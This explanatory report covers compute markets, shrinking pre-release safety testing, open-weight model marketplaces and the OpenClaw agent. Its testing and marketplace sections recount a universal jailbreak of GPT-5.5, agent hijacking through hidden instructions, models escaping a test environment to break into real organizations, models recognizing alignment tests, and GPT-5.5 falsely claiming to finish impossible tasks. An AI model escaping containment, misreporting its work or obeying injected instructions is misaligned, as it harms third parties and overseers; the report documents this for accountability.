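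The length of a contract can hurt a startup more than the price. One startup backed by Y Combinator, an investor in young companies, needed 120 chips for two months and could not find a suitable contract. If a cloud company had offered it the chips for two years with 30% upfront, the first payment would have equaled 7.2 months' rent, more than three times the cost of the two months it wanted, and it would still have owed the other 70%. Y Combinator eventually set up a cluster for its startups. Other young companies have signed with providers that have weak infrastructure or lack proper security, so the shortage can make their models and data easier to steal.

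Large developers are now renting from small cloud companies as well. According to the Wall Street Journal article that thezvi quotes, Anthropic agreed to spend up to $86 billion on Nvidia chips from two of them, Nscale and Lambda, through 2033 and 2034. Those contracts may finance chips that nobody would otherwise have bought, in which case they don't reduce the supply for other customers. In the meantime, a startup looking for a few hundred chips also has to compete with Anthropic.

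The documented complaints come from startups and their investors, and do not show that university groups and independent safety researchers are in the same position. Researchers who rent chips on the open market presumably face the same prices, and a nonprofit would find it harder than a startup to raise money against future sales. But the rental market may barely affect a group that uses its university's own machines or studies a finished model through the developer's paid interface. A survey of how much compute safety researchers requested, how much they received and which experiments they dropped would show how much the market affects them.

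### How much compute is left for everyone else

Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta) probably still had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20%. Much of the rest ran advertising and recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, and AI for images or biology. The estimates are tentative, partly because Google and Meta do not disclose how they divide their chips.

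This is good evidence against the idea that every chip Anthropic gains is one that a safety researcher loses. The supply also grows. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's roughly quadrupled. To show what would happen if that gap persisted, its researchers start the two leading developers at a combined 20%, so that after $t$ years their share is

$$s(t) = 0.20 \times \left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^t.$$

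In this illustration, the two companies' combined share of the world's compute passes 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five. Everyone else's compute still grows each year, but the growth slows from 2.75 times in the first year, close to the world's threefold growth, to about 1.3 times in the fifth. In the sixth year the two companies would need more chips than exist, so they would have to slow down or get the world to build chips faster.

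Most chips are used by their owners or leased under long contracts, so a startup can bid only for the ones that come up for rent. If a large developer takes most of those, the rental price jumps even though the developer's share of the world's chips barely changes. Epoch AI saw chip rental prices rise about 30% in the first months of 2026 and thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. One developer's gain can therefore be another's loss for months at a time, even if that isn't true over several years.

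Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts the compute a developer uses, regardless of who owns it, so the Colossus 1 lease moves 300,000 H100 equivalents from SpaceX's total to Anthropic's and leaves the world's total unchanged. But if SpaceX could not make good use of the chips, the lease put idle capacity to use, and it may have reduced Anthropic's competition with other renters for compute elsewhere.

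### Public compute for safety research

Governments and donors can give safety researchers access to chips without making them compete with paying customers. One way the United Kingdom has tried to do this is through its AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers that researchers submit proposals to use. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the largest of them when it opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. Colossus 1 has roughly 55 times as much processing power. Isambard-AI also serves medicine, climate science and other fields, so safety researchers get only part of its capacity.

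The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute, supports research on keeping AI systems under control. When it opened in 2025, it offered grants of up to £1 million and up to £5 million in Amazon cloud computing credits. Assuming an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound and a price of $3 per GPU-hour, £5 million would rent about 250 H100s for a year. That is enough for many experiments on small and medium models but far too little to train a frontier model.

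Credits rent fewer chips when prices rise. If the price in this example went up by 60%, the same £5 million would rent about 155 chips. A public supercomputer keeps its capacity when rental prices change, but it ages, and the government has to buy its replacement at the new price. Donated credits also raise a problem found in the Colossus lease, because Amazon competes with some of the developers whose models the researchers may want to examine. A donor has less chance to misuse its position if it hands over the credits at the start and lets someone else choose the projects.

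A much larger public program would still take very little of the industry's compute. A tenth of one percent of the AI compute operating at the end of 2025 would be about 16,000 H100s, or three supercomputers the size of Isambard-AI. But if the world's supply keeps tripling every year, a program of fixed size would become a smaller share of the total, as OpenAI's pledge did, so the government would have to keep buying compute to maintain its share.

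More chips would help most with open-weight models, whose parameters researchers can download and run on a public machine. Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the parameters of their leading models, so researchers need the developer's permission to study those models closely, however many chips the government provides.

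## Testing before release: short windows and few outside testers

Developers do give that permission to a few outside groups shortly before they release a closed model. These groups look for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards, so that the developer can fix what they find. But good testers are scarce, and a developer in a hurry may not want to spend time on testing.

### What a pre-release test involves

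A full test has five steps. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, gives examples of most of them.

1. The developer gives testers a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from near the end of training. It may add a version that refuses fewer requests, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. OpenAI provided both to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
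2. The testers run their tests. Software can run some of these unattended, while others need skilled people. AISI had GPT-5.5 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.
3. The testers report what they found, and the developer decides how serious it is.
4. The developer fixes the problems by retraining the model, adding filters or restricting who can use it.
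5. The testers repeat the relevant tests on the version that customers will get, since a fix may fail or open a new hole.

A short testing window usually leaves no time for the last step, because each step has to wait for the one before. If testers report a serious problem two days before launch, the developer may be able to make a quick fix, but nobody will have time to attack the fixed version.

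Faster deployment also makes testing before release less thorough, which tends to make a model look less capable than it is. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, testers with time for only three attempts would have had a 73% chance ($0.9^3$) of seeing no successes. Even with ten attempts, they would have had a 35% chance of seeing none, and they would have needed 22 for a 90% chance of seeing at least one. AISI also found that the model kept doing better as its token budget rose, up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

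Testers may also examine a model slightly different from the one released. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested GPT-5.5 checkpoints that differed a little from the released model and planned to repeat its evaluations afterward. It did not systematically check whether a determined user could get around the model's refusals.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com, says eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that tests were less thorough, with less time and fewer resources for reducing the risks that testers found. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4 but now sometimes allowed less than a week. One current tester called this reckless and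 said the company should be getting more cautious.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. When another reporter asked about the story the following week, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Automation could allow the company to run the same number of tests in less time. But the newspaper's sources also complained of fewer resources and less thorough work, which greater efficiency would not explain.

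The sources were anonymous, and testers nearly always want more time. GPT-4 is also a high standard for comparison, since OpenAI was then well ahead of everyone else and could wait. Still, the complaint has lasted. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. By then, testers seem to have considered weeks the normal amount of time.

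The claim that competition has shortened testing windows by 40 to 60 percent appears on machine-written wikis that credit it to the RAND Corporation. No known RAND document contains it, so it is not usable evidence.

### GPT-5.5: a fix that nobody outside could confirm

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. Its experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. It worked even when the model was acting as an agent, carrying out a task over many turns.

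OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. AISI could not verify that the final configuration worked, because the version it received had what the system card calls "a configuration issue". The model went on sale without that confirmation.

OpenAI had also hired outside experts to attack the safeguards, and it says the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that these campaigns had found and verified. This is reassuring about known attacks, but it is weaker evidence of how long a skilled attacker would need to find a new one. AISI had taken six hours to do so on the earlier version. OpenAI also scans conversations for dangerous cyber content and can suspend accounts, so it might still notice a successful jailbreak.

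In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argues that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He accepts that the new safeguards may be strong, but objects that OpenAI alone decided whether to release it and that nothing would have stopped Anthropic from doing the same.

In this case a developer left a safety check unfinished, but there is no clear link to a rival. OpenAI blamed a technical fault and did not say that it had run out of time, though time may still have mattered. Sending AISI a working version and repeating six hours of expert work should take only days, so OpenAI could presumably have finished the check if it had been willing to delay the launch. Even if a second six-hour attack had failed, that would have been only modest evidence that the safeguards were sound.

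### Testers as a shared resource

Several developers rely on the same testers. AISI and Irregular, a security startup that tests models' hacking abilities, both examined GPT-5.5 and also test models from OpenAI's competitors. One developer's pace can therefore affect how much time testers have for another's models.

Suppose a testing group has one team that works 48 weeks a year (all figures here are invented). Four developers each release four models a year, and the team spends three weeks testing each model, which fills its year. If one developer doubles its pace to eight models, the team has 20 models to test and only 2.4 weeks for each, including those from the three developers that changed nothing. To keep three-week tests, the team would have to turn away four models.

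The yearly average also understates the workload for testers in the busiest weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI both released major models on February 5, 2026, so any group testing both would have needed two teams at once. Hiring more testers is difficult because people who can judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a bank are scarce and can earn more elsewhere.

Tests are getting more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, was asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal told Axios that to do this responsibly he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments for information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. One frontier developer suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

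Developers also control how much testing is possible in the time they allow. Testers often share a single connection to the model with a usage cap, and they reach the cap before they can run a large evaluation. Developers could raise the cap, but the extra queries would take computing capacity they could use elsewhere.

Developers grant all this access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, told Axios that testers "have to stay on their good side". He thinks this dependence causes the short windows, limited access and expensive tests. A tester that insists on two more weeks may not be invited to test the next model, and each developer knows that its rivals' testers face the same risk. Government institutes don't need the developers' fees, but they also need their permission to test models.

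The testers' complaints are good evidence that developers give them too little time and access. None of the complaints describes a testing group cutting one developer's test to make room for another's, so that part of the example remains hypothetical.

### One contractor, four developers

In 2026 a mistake at Irregular affected four frontier developers at once. By September 2025, OpenAI was already citing the company's evaluations in several system cards, and Anthropic and the UK government were using its scoring framework, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) describes Irregular as a three-year-old company worth $450 million, far smaller than the developers that depended on it.

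Irregular asked models to break into fictitious targets inside an environment that was meant to be closed. Irregular had mistakenly left it connected to the internet, and some of the models broke into real organizations. In these tests, the developers deliberately weaken a model's safeguards to measure its full abilities, so the closed environment is the main protection for everyone else.

The four developers were Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google:

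| Developer | When it disclosed its case | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 30, 2026 | Three models compromised systems at three organizations |
| OpenAI | August 4 | A model exploited a real website that shared a name with the fictitious target |
| Meta | August 6 | A model broke into a real company for the same reason |
| Google | Mid-September | A Gemini model got into three companies' systems in May |

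Anthropic found its cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Meta and Anthropic both traced their cases to Irregular's error. Irregular told CNBC that Google's case was "the same issue" as the earlier ones, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. OpenAI's better-known attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July was a separate incident. OpenAI (2026) says it is unrelated to the others, though The Next Web blames Irregular's environment for it too.

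Irregular told all four AI labs about the incidents in late July. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, traces how the public then found out in stages, with Google disclosing last. Google had not thought the incidents worth disclosing because they did not harm the hacked companies, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. It also did not count them as misalignment, because the model stopped once it identified the systems as real. Outsiders learned of a fault in a shared testing service only when each customer chose to disclose it.

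After the incidents, Irregular paused the evaluations involved. It also cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new way to contain them. This makes the tests safer but may make some of them less realistic. AISI had given models internet access in its own tests so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, but it also had trouble with models taking actions outside the test. A developer with no incident of its own may now get a less informative test from Irregular because of what happened with other companies' models.

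No published account attributes Irregular's mistake to a developer rushing the company. The earliest known cases date from April, and Irregular did not alert the companies until late July, so a rush before one particular launch probably did not cause the mistake. The incidents therefore show how much developers depend on a single tester, but they are not an example of displacement by a faster rival. Outsiders can't investigate much further. A critic quoted by the security news site The Record complained that Irregular's account gave no dates and no criteria for checking its improvements.

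### What three weeks of testing costs

For a developer, the price of a longer test depends partly on how long it can expect its model to stay ahead. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the top place, and each held it for a median of about seven weeks. If a developer delays a finished model by three weeks and its rivals keep to their dates, it loses

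$$\frac{3}{7} \approx 43\%$$

of a typical lead. That sounds prohibitive, but the seven weeks count models and not companies, and a developer often overtakes itself. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o3-pro took the lead in June 2025, followed by its GPT-5 in August and GPT-5 Pro in October. No rival took the top place until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18. OpenAI therefore led for 161 days, although none of the three models led for much more than 60.

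| Length of test | Median lead of one model (49 days) | Longest lead since GPT-4, by o1 (98 days) | OpenAI's run in 2025 (161 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| 3 weeks | 43% | 21% | 13% |
| 6 months | More than the whole lead | More than the whole lead | More than the whole lead |

Some of the leads are also too small for customers to notice. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. The top score rose by about 11 points in the 259 days between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or less than one point every three weeks. The uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro is about 12 points wide. A developer that delays a release by three weeks may therefore lose headlines, and the customers who follow them, without falling measurably behind.

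GPT-5.5 is an example of how misleading the median can be. When OpenAI released it, the leader was OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 Pro, which had been on top for seven weeks. The first model from another company to outscore GPT-5.4 Pro was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on May 28. OpenAI could have tested GPT-5.5 for another three weeks and still had the top publicly available model on the index throughout. OpenAI could not have known this in April, and it had good reason to expect strong competition. Its main rival, Anthropic, had already built a stronger model, Mythos, which the index does not score, but had chosen to restrict access to it.

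The same data can be used to test whether shorter leads explain shorter testing periods. If OpenAI had skipped its six months of testing and its rivals had kept to their release dates, GPT-4 would have led for about 535 days instead of 352, so testing used up roughly a third of the possible lead. A developer willing to give up the same proportion today, and still lead for seven weeks, would test for about 25 days. Shorter leads could therefore explain a fall from six months of testing to three or four weeks, but not to less than a week, unless developers have also become less willing to give up part of a lead. This calculation is rough and based on one old model, but it allows for substantial other causes.

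### Other reasons for shorter tests

OpenAI's own explanation is automation, which must be part of the answer. For GPT-5.5, the company took recent conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the last reply, and used software to label the results. AISI has released a tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough, which saves computing time without making the result much worse. But finding a new jailbreak still took AISI's experts several hours.

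Automated tests are also getting harder to interpret, because models increasingly recognize them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.5 showed clear signs of suspecting an alignment test in 22.1% of samples, compared with 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4. A person then has to work out whether the model would behave as well outside the test.

Developers also release models more often, and each differs less from the one before. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive* notes that the jumps between leading models have become faster but smaller. A developer can reasonably reuse some of its earlier test results when little has changed, but it is hard to know in advance what has changed. GPT-5.5 came out seven weeks after GPT-5.4, and its Pro version scored only about three points higher on Epoch AI's index. Yet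 GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated network attack, which GPT-5.4 had never done. On one of Apollo's tests, it lied about having finished an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7%.

Continuous monitoring gives developers another reason to test less before launch. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and change the safeguards within hours. OpenAI also invited selected researchers to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.5's biological safeguards after its release. Real users try things that no tester thought of, so some of this work is better done after launch. But developers who rely on monitoring find a weakness only once the public can exploit it, and the first people to exploit it may not report it.

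Some testers, including Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, want outside testing to begin during training rather than be concentrated in the weeks before release. Hobbhahn argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests, as the Hugging Face attack suggests. Starting earlier would also ease the time pressure before launch, since testers would already know the model when the final version arrived. They would need much longer access than most get now, perhaps as evaluators embedded in the company.

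Competition remains a plausible cause of the shortest windows. The Financial Times' sources described a company hurrying to release models while its rivals did the same, and the other explanations do not fit well with the sources' complaint about resources. The evidence does not include a case in which a developer shortened a planned test after a rival's announcement. Developers could supply such evidence by publishing, for each model, the planned and actual dates of every outside test and the reason for any check they left unfinished.

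## Model marketplaces: DeepSeek and other open-weight models

Once a developer puts a model's weights (its parameters) online, anyone can download it, test it and sell access to it. Within days it may appear on a model marketplace, a service that offers many developers' models through one account, beside models whose developers spent weeks testing them. These developers compete for the same customers, and one that skips its tests might win some of them from one that doesn't.

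### Changing models in one line

OpenRouter is the leading marketplace of this kind. For example, a company that sells an email assistant can send its users' requests to OpenRouter, which passes each one to a provider that runs the chosen model on its own chips. OpenRouter mainly earns a percentage fee, which is 5.5% when customers buy credit, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025).

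Every request to OpenRouter has the same format, so a developer can switch models by changing the one line that names the model, for example from "anthropic/claude-sonnet-4" to "deepseek/deepseek-v3-0324". Based on figures in *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), that change would have cut the average price of a million tokens from about $1.94 to $0.39 in 2025. OpenRouter can also choose the cheapest or fastest provider of a model automatically, and customers can name a second model to use if the first fails.

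Microsoft's Azure catalog is more selective than Hugging Face because Microsoft decides which models to list. On Hugging Face, developers upload weights that other people download and run on their own machines.

Most firms switch models less than this suggests. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and that most of the others used one model for over 90% of their work. Switching takes work because a new model may need different instructions, and the firm has to check that its product still works.

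### What the buyer sees

A model's page on OpenRouter shows its price, speed, uptime and most active apps. Demirer and colleagues also mention data retention policies among the listed features, but no safety tests. OpenRouter ranks models by how many tokens they process, and a model that skipped its safety tests can rank as high as one that passed them. A customer who wants the cheapest model that is good enough in effect solves

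$$\min_j \; p_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_j \ge q_{\min},$$

where $p_j$ is the price of model $j$, $q_j$ is its score on capability tests and $q_{\min}$ is the lowest score the customer will accept. Safety testing has no place in this rule, so a developer that tests for three weeks loses the sale if testing makes its model more expensive or too late.

The same thing can happen between providers of one model, since more than 20 companies sell access to some open-weight models. Suppose, with invented figures, that one provider charges 40 cents per million tokens and another charges 44 because it screens requests for dangerous content. If a customer asks for the lowest price, all of their requests go to the first provider, and they may never learn that the second offered screening.

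### DeepSeek from R1 to V4

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in January 2025. Microsoft added it to the Azure catalog nine days later. Microsoft said that R1 had undergone red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), security reviews and automated assessments of its behavior, but the announcement did not include the results. Azure filtered the model's content by default, though customers could opt out.

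In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a much fuller evaluation. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, so the results don't reflect any filters that DeepSeek or another host might add.

One set of tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on the leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American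 models.

CAISI's assignment was political, since President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models and the commerce secretary presented the results as proof of American dominance. But the gaps it found are large, and other researchers can repeat the tests on DeepSeek's models because their weights are public.

CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. The models' poor security evidently did not deter many people, although most users downloaded them before CAISI published its figures.

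DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, Shakeel Hashim pointed out that the model's system card did not mention any safety tests before release. DeepSeek may have tested V3.2 without publishing the results. Hashim thought the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but he objected that nobody can take back an open-weight model if it turns out to be dangerous. He also worried that American companies would find it easier to justify cutting corners if untested models were going to exist anyway. Those companies would then be dropping safety checks in imitation of DeepSeek, but he gave no example of a company that had done so.

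The evidence on DeepSeek's later models is incomplete. In May, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of V4 Pro that covered capability and cost but not safeguards. It put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own benchmarks showed a gap of about two months. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that V4 Pro refused every plainly harmful request but that simple attacks defeated its safeguards almost every time. These results may not apply to V4.1 Flash, a later DeepSeek model that was the most used model on OpenRouter in October.

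A developer that doesn't report safety tests may still have worked on safety. Z.ai, another Chinese company, published no results on safeguards or agent security for its GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model and that it refused most malicious questions about hacking. However, it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software.

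### Kimi K3

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, at first without the weights. A week later the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, K3 had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. In the other, it had to attack the simulated company network that AISI had used to test GPT-5.5.

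| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws that gave the model full control | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | Not stated | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

K3 was well behind the frontier but ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for hacking a month earlier. It completed one attack, so it can sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it initial access. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

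K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. UK AISI and CAISI had switched off some safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so the table compares what the models are capable of, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Moonshot later released K3's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-5.5, Moonshot cannot monitor or suspend people who run K3 on their own machines.

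### The share taken by Chinese models

The best first-hand figures come from Aubakirova and colleagues at OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, who studied records of more than 100 trillion tokens. Chinese open-weight models' weekly share of tokens was as low as 1.2% in late 2024, but averaged 13% over the following year and neared 30% in some weeks.

The share grew much faster in 2026. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* covers the first half of the year, and JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026) analyzes twelve months of OpenRouter's public data. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) give weekly totals for the autumn.

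| Period | Chinese models' share of OpenRouter tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to November 2025 | 13% on average (open-weight models only) | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| From February 8, 2026 | Over 30% every week, at times 46% | The Decoder |
| July 2026 | Nearly two-thirds | JDN |
| October 5 to 11, 2026 | At least 50% | Global Times |
| Week to November 22, 2026 | At least 53% | Yicai Global |

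The autumn shares are minimums because the published national totals seem to cover only models near the top of the ranking. The February figures conflict, even though Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and The Decoder both cite the broadcaster CNBC. Global Times gives 6 to 13 percent. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, but the 2026 totals count models by country, so they may include some closed ones.

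OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. As JDN points out, many businesses buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud company, which is probably why OpenAI has never led the ranking. The ranking also leaves out people who run downloaded weights on their own machines. Download counts include some of these people, but the counts vary widely between models. CAISI found that a month after its release, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads from Hugging Face as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss had at the same age.

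### Whose customers they were

Other countries' models can gain traffic even as Chinese models take a larger share. OpenRouter's monthly traffic grew from about 21 trillion tokens in September 2025 to more than 380 trillion eleven months later. Even if other countries' models had handled all of the traffic at the start and only a third at the end, their volume would have grown sixfold.

The most direct evidence on substitution is a student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026). Lisk grouped models by developer and tier, then estimated how customers responded when a group's average price changed. He estimated that a 10% price increase for one open-weight product would raise use of another open-weight product by about 1.3%, but use of a closed one by less than 0.1%. If so, DeepSeek's gains would come mostly from other open-weight developers, such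 as Meta and Mistral.

This result is limited by Lisk's data, which end in February 2026, before Chinese models took the lead. He also had to assume how much of the market lies outside OpenRouter, although the contrast held when he varied that assumption. A price change also differs from the launch of a much better model. Demirer and colleagues studied launches and found that Anthropic's new Sonnet models mainly took customers from older Sonnet models, while two successful models from Google and xAI caused no immediate losses elsewhere.

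Some customers have left Anthropic, which tests its models. The Decoder reports that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and that its chief executive, Flo Crivello, said the switch saved millions. Lindy's users lost whatever protection Anthropic's classifiers had given them.

When a developer loses token share to cheaper models, its share of market revenue falls by less. If Chinese models handled half of all tokens at a tenth of the price, they would earn only about 9% of the revenue. China's six leading AI companies together earn roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. The cycle in which a faster rival wins customers and spends the revenue on compute is therefore weak here.

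### Low prices or skipped tests

Customers tend to give price as their reason for choosing open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues found these models about 90% cheaper than closed ones with similar benchmark scores. Skipping safety tests can explain very little of that gap. Suppose a thorough round of testing costs $5 million. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 41 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in one October week, so ten such weeks would spread the cost over 410 trillion tokens, or about one cent per million. Permanent safeguards cost more, but even one as expensive as Anthropic's early classifiers would account for only about a fifth of the price. The gap more likely comes from competition between providers that can all run the same weights, and from those providers not having to recover the cost of training.

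Price does not fully explain which models people use either. Across the models on OpenRouter, Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. Because this compares different models, and the cheaper ones are often worse, it probably understates how much a given customer cares about price. But DeepSeek also kept its lead after it raised the prices of its newest flagship models in August 2026. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* suggests that people chose the company's early models because they were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough.

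Skipping tests could still help a developer by saving time. New open-weight models can win substantial use within weeks, so an early release may matter among developers of similar models. It matters less in competition with frontier models, since V4 Pro was already about eight months behind them and three more weeks of testing would have kept the gap under nine. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek skipped tests to beat a rival, or that an American developer cut its own tests because of DeepSeek. Lindy's move comes closest to displacement, but Crivello attributed it to cost.

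### What a host can do

A host could require test results before listing a model, or run its own tests, but the number of models makes this hard. Demirer and colleagues counted about 250 available models in January 2025 and 650 in December, an increase of roughly eight a week. Registries of add-ons for AI agents have a similar problem.

But few of these models get much use. Lisk found that only 53 models reached OpenRouter's weekly top 30 over six months, and they handled about 95% of the tokens. Since 31 of them were already active in the first week, a host that had tested those would have had to test fewer than one new popular model a week. It could limit traffic to each new model until the model passed its safety tests. A model with few users can still be dangerous, so the host would also have to test any unusually capable one.

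Another option is for hosts to filter requests and answers by default, as Microsoft did with R1 on Azure. A host that runs a model on its own computers can do this even if the developer built in no safeguards. Filtering works best if customers need a good reason to turn it off. Hosts can also publish warnings. If OpenRouter showed a model's hijacking rate next to its price, a company building an email agent could see that a cheap model might cost it more later. Warnings would do little to deter customers who want a model that helps with attacks.

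Removing a model is the last resort, and it works poorly once people have copies. After its release, Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator, was found to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. Transformer reports that the hosted copy eventually came down but the model still circulates widely. The other measures have the same weakness, because someone who downloads the weights can run them without the host's filter and train the model to stop refusing requests. A developer that discovers a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot repair the copies people already have.

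Hosts also compete with each other. The number of companies running models for customers grew from 27 to 90 in 2025, so a model that one host rejects is easy to place with another. A strict host would lose that business without keeping the model off the market, unless the other large hosts adopted the same rule. Even then, the rule would mainly protect ordinary customers, who use whatever is easiest to buy, and a determined attacker could still download the weights.

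### The case for open weights

Open release makes outside scrutiny much easier. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and tested it on its own servers, so Z.ai could not limit the test in the ways testers of closed models complain about. Researchers can also study an open-weight model's internal workings. Much of what the public knows about DeepSeek's weak safeguards comes from this kind of access.

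Lower prices can also benefit safety if they let a university group or a small company afford experiments that it could not run on a closed model. A customer who holds the weights does not depend on one supplier's prices, rules or survival. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued after K3's release that a world relying on a single model would have a single point of failure (Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*). He also said that free AI should be great for chips. Hashim argues in the same article that Chinese developers have much worse safety practices than American ones and that publishing weights could spread dangerous abilities to groups outside any government's control.

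Developers could keep many of these benefits by selling access to a model first and publishing its weights only after outsiders have tested it. Moonshot's schedule for K3 left up to eleven days between opening access and publishing the weights. AISI and CAISI published their results on the seventh day, but they had run only a few tests, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model. There is no sign that Moonshot would have withheld the weights if the results had been worse.

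## An agent framework that grew before it was secured: OpenClaw

Open release also lets one programmer put a powerful AI tool into wide use without company testing. In November 2025 Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software developer, released what Binns (2026) describes as a weekend project. He first called it Clawdbot, renamed it Moltbot after a legal challenge from Anthropic, and had settled on OpenClaw by the end of January, according to ARY News' *OpenClaw creates a social network for AI agents* (2026).

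OpenClaw is an AI agent that users install on their own computer, connect to a model such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, and instruct through WhatsApp or another chat app. It can read and write files, browse the web, run programs and send messages. It also works on a schedule, so it can check an inbox every morning or continue a long task while its owner is out (TechRadar, *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw*). People extend it with add-ons called skills, which are mainly written instructions for a new kind of job, and share them on a public registry called ClawHub.

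Much of OpenClaw's appeal came from the access it allowed. Users could let it act unattended across their accounts and install skills from strangers. An ordinary chatbot drafts an email and leaves the user to send it, while a more cautious agent might ask before sending, or load only add-ons that its maker had reviewed.

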